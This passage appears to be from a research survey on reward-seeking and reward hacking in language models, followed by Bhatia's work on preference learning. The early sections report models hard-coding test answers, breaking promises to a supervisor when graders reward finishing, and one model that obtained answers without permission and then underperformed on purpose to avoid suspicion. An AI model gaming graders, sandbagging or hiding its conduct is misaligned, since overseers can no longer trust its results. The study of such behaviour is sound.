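The agents studied in 2022 had no concept of reward. A language model may have been trained on many descriptions of how developers train and test such models, and it can reason about which outputs are likely to score well with a grader, the process that scores them.

Researchers call this *reward-seeking*, which differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat by writing code that merely passes the tests, but holds back only because it expects a grader to catch it. That model is reward-seeking even though it doesn't hack. A boat that circles for points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

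Ordinary reward hacking is common in language models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, training on the test data or playing down problems.

The best evidence on whether more training makes this worse is about reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while users or developers prefer ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, they said the reverse.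 The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them)

A model that ignores graders should show no positive gap. Training on any document about comprehensions might make a model use them more, but that happens to both copies, so it cancels out.

Across 14 coding tests, the gap tended to rise as the run went on. It stayed fairly flat when the researchers set users against developers and left out the grader, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to everybody. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if they had said that graders reward honesty. For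 an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This agrees with the 2022 paper's result on training time. Højmark and colleagues used none of that paper's simulators or detectors, so their finding is separate evidence rather than a sign of its influence. The finding doesn't show how often the finished o3 hacks in normal use. All the versions came from a single run, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

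In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 but did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

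The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one. In the toy model, even a tendency that starts out very rare can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a general way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which could eventually be used to test such arguments on real models.

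*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait can spread without being rewarded. In its simplest experiment, the reward depends only on the quality of an action, but a second trait is correlated with quality. Training makes the second trait more common if the correlation is positive and makes it fade if the correlation is negative. This hitchhiking could therefore give a model unwanted habits even when the reward is correct.

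Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model to hack openly makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, and that *inoculation prompting* partly prevents this. The technique changes the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour comes closer to following them. It isn't meant to stop the hacking itself.

### Detection when the model expects to be graded

A competent reward-seeker is hard to catch with a method like Polynomaly's, which compares a model's actions with those of a well-behaved model. The two act differently only when no grader is watching or the grader rewards the wrong thing, so comparing them under correct grading shows no difference.

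Reading the model's reasoning only sometimes helps. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

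Developers have started to examine models' internal activity instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure can't be compared with the o3 results, because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

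The contrastive method avoids some of these problems by changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference outright in the prompt, because a capable model may take that as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code the way the user wanted. To check their measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. One, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for another, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

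Steinhardt, Bhatia's co-author on the 2022 paper, has since proposed a more ambitious approach to detection. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) describes an AI system that would answer questions about another model, including whether it is hacking on a particular input or trying to solve the task. The system would first learn from a large collection of experiments on that model, then practise on oversight tasks with answers that researchers can verify, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language. Finding enough verified answers may be difficult. Pan and colleagues could label their 74 policies because the simulators calculated the true reward, but nothing comparable exists for most of what a language model does. Models that researchers have trained to hack on purpose, like Redwood's, could supply some of the answers if hacking that develops by accident looks similar.

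## Learning objectives from human comparisons and behaviour

In the traffic, COVID, Riverraid and glucose experiments, designers wrote the rewards by hand. Four of Bhatia's other papers study how to use people's answers or behaviour to learn what they want, and together the papers examine the three assumptions that his thesis lists. The usual starting point is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one.

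### Comfort, speed and the Blackwell winner

A self-driving car could run one of two programs. Program A aims for comfort and program B for speed, and 60% of people prefer A overall. A third program, R, chooses between them by coin toss. Against A, R should win 50% of comparisons when the coin picks A and 40% when it picks B. That averages to 45%, so R ought to lose to A.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) use this hypothetical example in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* to show how the averaging can fail. Most people prefer R to both A and B, because A is slow and B is uncomfortable, while R is acceptable in both speed and comfort. Knowing only that 60% chose A over B would not be enough to predict this.

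A standard way to pick a winner from the averaged comparisons is the *von Neumann winner*, a random mix of options that wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, counting a tie as half a win. It always exists, even when preferences run in a circle, as GPT-4's did in the SuperHF tests. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the mix that plays each move a third of the time. In the car example, it is A, so this method would miss R.

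The paper's remedy is to ask about comfort and speed separately. Write P(π, π′) for the list of scores that a mix π gets against a mix π′, with one score per criterion giving the share of comparisons that π wins. The designer also chooses a *target set* S, which contains every list of scores that would be acceptable. The *Blackwell winner* is the mix π that achieves

min over π of max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S)

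The inner step finds the rival π′ that leaves π furthest from the target set. The outer step picks the π that minimizes this worst-case distance. The name comes from David Blackwell, who used target sets in 1956 to study repeated games.

Suppose 90% of people find program A more comfortable than program B, 90% find B faster, and the target set requires a score of at least 0.4 on each criterion. Against B, A scores 0.9 on comfort but only 0.1 on speed, so it misses the target by 0.3. B misses by the same amount against A. The mix R scores 0.3 on comfort and 0.7 on speed against A, and the reverse against B, so it never misses by more than 0.1. No other mix does better, so R is the Blackwell winner.

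No weighted average of the two criteria singles out R. A wins if comfort gets more than half the weight, B wins if it gets less, and every mix ties if the weights are equal. Bhatia and colleagues proved that a suitable target set can reproduce any weighting, while some Blackwell winners match no weighting. With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

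They also worked out that about d²k/ε² comparisons are enough for d options, k criteria and an error of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, and that no method can do much better. The error is how much further the chosen mix lies from the target set than the best possible mix does. With five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 12,500 comparisons, and halving the error quadruples that number.

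#### The driving study

To test the idea on people, the researchers animated a car driven by five new programs on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. A kept right and went slowly, B kept left and went as fast as it could, C was cautious, D tended to move towards other cars and obstacles, and E kept to the centre lane and aimed to get ahead. Fifty people recruited online compared every pair on five criteria and said which they would rather ride in. C won overall and under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried.

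The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting any answers. One required at least 40% on collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on everything else, and led to R1, a mix of all five programs. The other required 25% on every criterion and a total of 90% for aggressiveness and collision risk. It led to R2, which was about 65% E and 31% C.

A second group of 41 people judged the mixes. R2 beat C with 66% of the votes (p = 0.0298), but R1 lost to C, which 71% preferred. The researchers hypothesized that some target set would produce a mix better than C, so they had two chances to succeed. A standard correction for two tests would put p near 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. R2 also roughly tied with E, at 51%.

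The theory drops the averaging assumption for overall preferences but keeps it for each criterion. If the assumption holds for each criterion, the first group's answers predict how the mixes should have done against C. The table compares these predictions, calculated for this report from the published figures, with the second group's votes.

| Share preferring the mix to C | R1, predicted | R1, actual | R2, predicted | R2, actual |
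|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |

Averaging fails about as badly on the separate criteria as it does overall. With 41 voters, chance alone could easily move a figure by 8 points, but several are off by more than 20. One likely reason is that the mixes chose a new program every 18 time steps, so viewers saw a car that kept changing its style rather than one that followed a single program chosen by coin toss before the trip. People rated R2 above C on everything except quickness, so it did not win as the compromise the theory would suggest. The study shows that a mix can beat the overall favourite, but it gives little support to the theory's explanation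 of why.

The target set is also a hand-written objective. Both sets favoured safe driving and looked reasonable in advance, but people liked the mix that one produced and disliked the other. Bhatia and colleagues left open whether a program could choose the set instead of a person.

#### The Blackwell winner in language models

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Blackwell winner from the NeurIPS 2020 paper to training language models. A second language model judges pairs of answers against a checklist written for each prompt. The judge's preferences were often cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Asking it about each checklist item separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

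The original definition is impractical at this scale, because finding the worst rival would mean training another language model to play against the first. Zhang and colleagues let the rival depart from a fixed reference model only at a price. They choose the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

min over criteria and rivals π′ of [π's score against π′ + β × (divergence of π′ from the reference model)]

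With the penalty included, a formula gives the best rival directly, so only one model needs training. For each prompt, the algorithm, PROSPER, finds the checklist item on which the model currently does worst and trains the model on that item.

PROSPER raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, and from 37.1 to 55.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. A version that used one overall verdict from the judge scored 44.2 and 55.3, so separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. The judge used in training also preferred PROSPER's answers to the original model's about three-quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because PROSPER's model was trained to produce answers that judge preferred, while a different model graded the benchmarks.

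Zhang and colleagues look only at the worst criterion, so they don't have to choose thresholds. A trivial item on their checklists, which a language model wrote, can therefore lower the score as much as a vital one.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use target sets for a related problem, in which groups of users disagree about how much each objective matters. Each group gets its own target set, and training aims for the region where all the sets overlap. They estimate the importance of an objective from how often people mention it, which lets users make part of the designer's choice. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that widely deployed RLHF systems don't use these methods, and that Blackwell's guarantees don't fully carry over to neural networks.

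### Which mistakes cost most

Even when people agree on the right answer in every situation, their answers can leave out information a learner needs. Misreading a stop sign is much worse than misreading a postbox, but a set of correctly labelled photographs doesn't show how serious either mistake is. A model that could label everything correctly wouldn't need this information. Most models will make some mistakes, and which ones are preferable depends on how serious each one is.

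Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, give an example with three equally common kinds of situation and two decision rules. Each rule gets one kind wrong, so both have an error rate of one third, and correct labels can't show which is better, however many there are. Ordinary comparisons don't help either, because they rank mistakes about the same object. A person can say that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red light, but that doesn't show whether the model should get the stop sign right or the postbox right.

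In a *k-comparison*, the learner asks which of two sets of decisions, made across k situations, is better in total. With k = 2, the learner can tell the two rules apart by asking whether it is better to get the stop sign right and the postbox wrong, or the other way round.

#### How Comptron works

The paper's algorithm, Comptron, estimates the "utility gap" for each situation, which is how much better the right decision is than the wrong one. It first uses ordinary comparisons to find the right decisions and 2-comparisons to find the situation with the largest gap. It then measures every other gap relative to the largest by repeated halving.

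Suppose the stop sign has the largest gap, which counts as 1, and the postbox's true gap is 0.3. With k = 16, Comptron asks three questions about the postbox:

| Round | Which is it more important to get right? | Answer | Remaining range for the postbox's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 postboxes or 4 stop signs | Stop signs | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 postboxes or 2 stop signs | Postboxes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
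| 3 | 8 postboxes or 3 stop signs | Stop signs | 0.25 to 0.375 |

In round 1, eight postboxes are worth 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 stop signs, which is less than four, so the gap is below one half. Comptron's final estimate is the top of the remaining range, 0.375. In general, Comptron takes log₂(k) − 1 rounds, and its error is at most 2/k of the largest gap, or one eighth of it when k = 16.

The learner then picks the decision rule with the highest estimated total. The loss from not knowing the true costs is proportional to 1/k, so doubling the size of the questions halves it. The loss is also proportional to how often the best available rule makes mistakes, so it is zero if that rule makes none.

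Bhatia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/k rate in the worst case, because questions with few situations can't reveal small differences. If one gap is 1 and another is either 0.95 or 0.99, every question with at most 16 situations gets the same answer in both cases. Comptron isn't the best method for every problem, but the alternative in the paper needs on the order of nᵏ questions for n situations, or about 100 million for 100 situations and k = 4.

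Larger questions are also harder for people. Comptron can cope with random mistakes by repeating each question, and the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the chance of a wrong answer. This factor is about 1.6 if people are wrong 10% of the time and 25 if they are wrong 40% of the time. Repetition can't fix a consistent bias, and people may well become more biased as the questions grow. The paper leaves this problem for future work. It also assumes that errors add up, so that eight misread postboxes are exactly eight times as bad as one. Someone who thinks any misread stop sign is unacceptable couldn't say how many misread postboxes would be equally bad.

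### Learning from imperfect behaviour

A program can infer what people want by watching what they do instead of asking them questions. To do this, it needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual model is that they choose better actions more often, with some random error. Real people are also short-sighted and overconfident, and no model captures all their biases. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much an imperfect model harms these inferences.

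Their first, discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the inferred reward. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a program observes one setting and infers from it whether they prefer low or high settings. The person prefers low settings and behaves just as the model predicts, except for a strong attraction to a sliver of settings next to 1. The sliver is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But if the observed setting falls inside it, the program will infer that the person prefers high settings.

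Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the observations are. Under two assumptions, they proved a much better result:

average of (inferred parameters − true parameters)² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the human model)

The parameters are the numbers that define the reward. The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), averaged over the situations the person reaches.

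One assumption is that only one set of reward parameters best explains the person's behaviour. The other is that both the real and the assumed policies are *strongly log-concave* in these parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least an amount c, so it has at most one peak. For example, if increasing the reward for chocolate has started to make someone less likely to choose vanilla, increasing it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again.

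For example, suppose a person aims at a point on a line but lands 0.2 too far to the right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The model has the same spread but assumes no bias. The divergence is 0.02 and c is 1, so the bound on the squared error is 0.04. The program places the target 0.2 too far to the right, so its squared error exactly equals the bound. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence reduces the bound on the distance by only about 29%.

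The second assumption can fail in ordinary settings. The paper describes a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could infer a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

#### Tests with simulated and human players

In three simulated grids, a demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3. Its moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a program had to infer the landing pad's position from the behaviour of demonstrators that misjudged their engines or were still learning. In both settings, small errors in the model of the demonstrator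 led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate their combined play and treated it as the true human behaviour. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually blended in more of the human policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model improved.

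This test was favourable because blending in the right answer moves a model straight towards the truth, and researchers modelling real people don't have that answer. The program also had to infer only one number.

A larger limitation is that the bound does not guarantee safe behaviour. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward's parameters because some environments greatly magnify small differences between the learned and true rewards, which rules out a general performance guarantee. An agent can magnify these differences too. In the highway merge, average speed was a good proxy for commute time until a car parked on the ramp. A nearly correct learned reward may therefore be good enough for a weak agent but still be hacked by a stronger one.

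### Which policies to show people

People can judge only so many policies, so a designer has to choose which ones to show them. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, study a learner that collects n noisy scores from people, fits a reward to them and picks the policy with the highest predicted score. Their method selects a few policies that differ in the ways that matter most for the reward, and has people score each one repeatedly to average out the noise. The learner does better with a smaller class of policies to search and, more surprisingly, with a larger class of possible rewards. The researchers attribute the second result to many of those rewards having similar best policies. In a simulation without human judges, the loss shrank as n^−0.28, close to the theoretical prediction of n^−0.27. At the predicted rate, halving the loss takes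 about 13 times as many scores.
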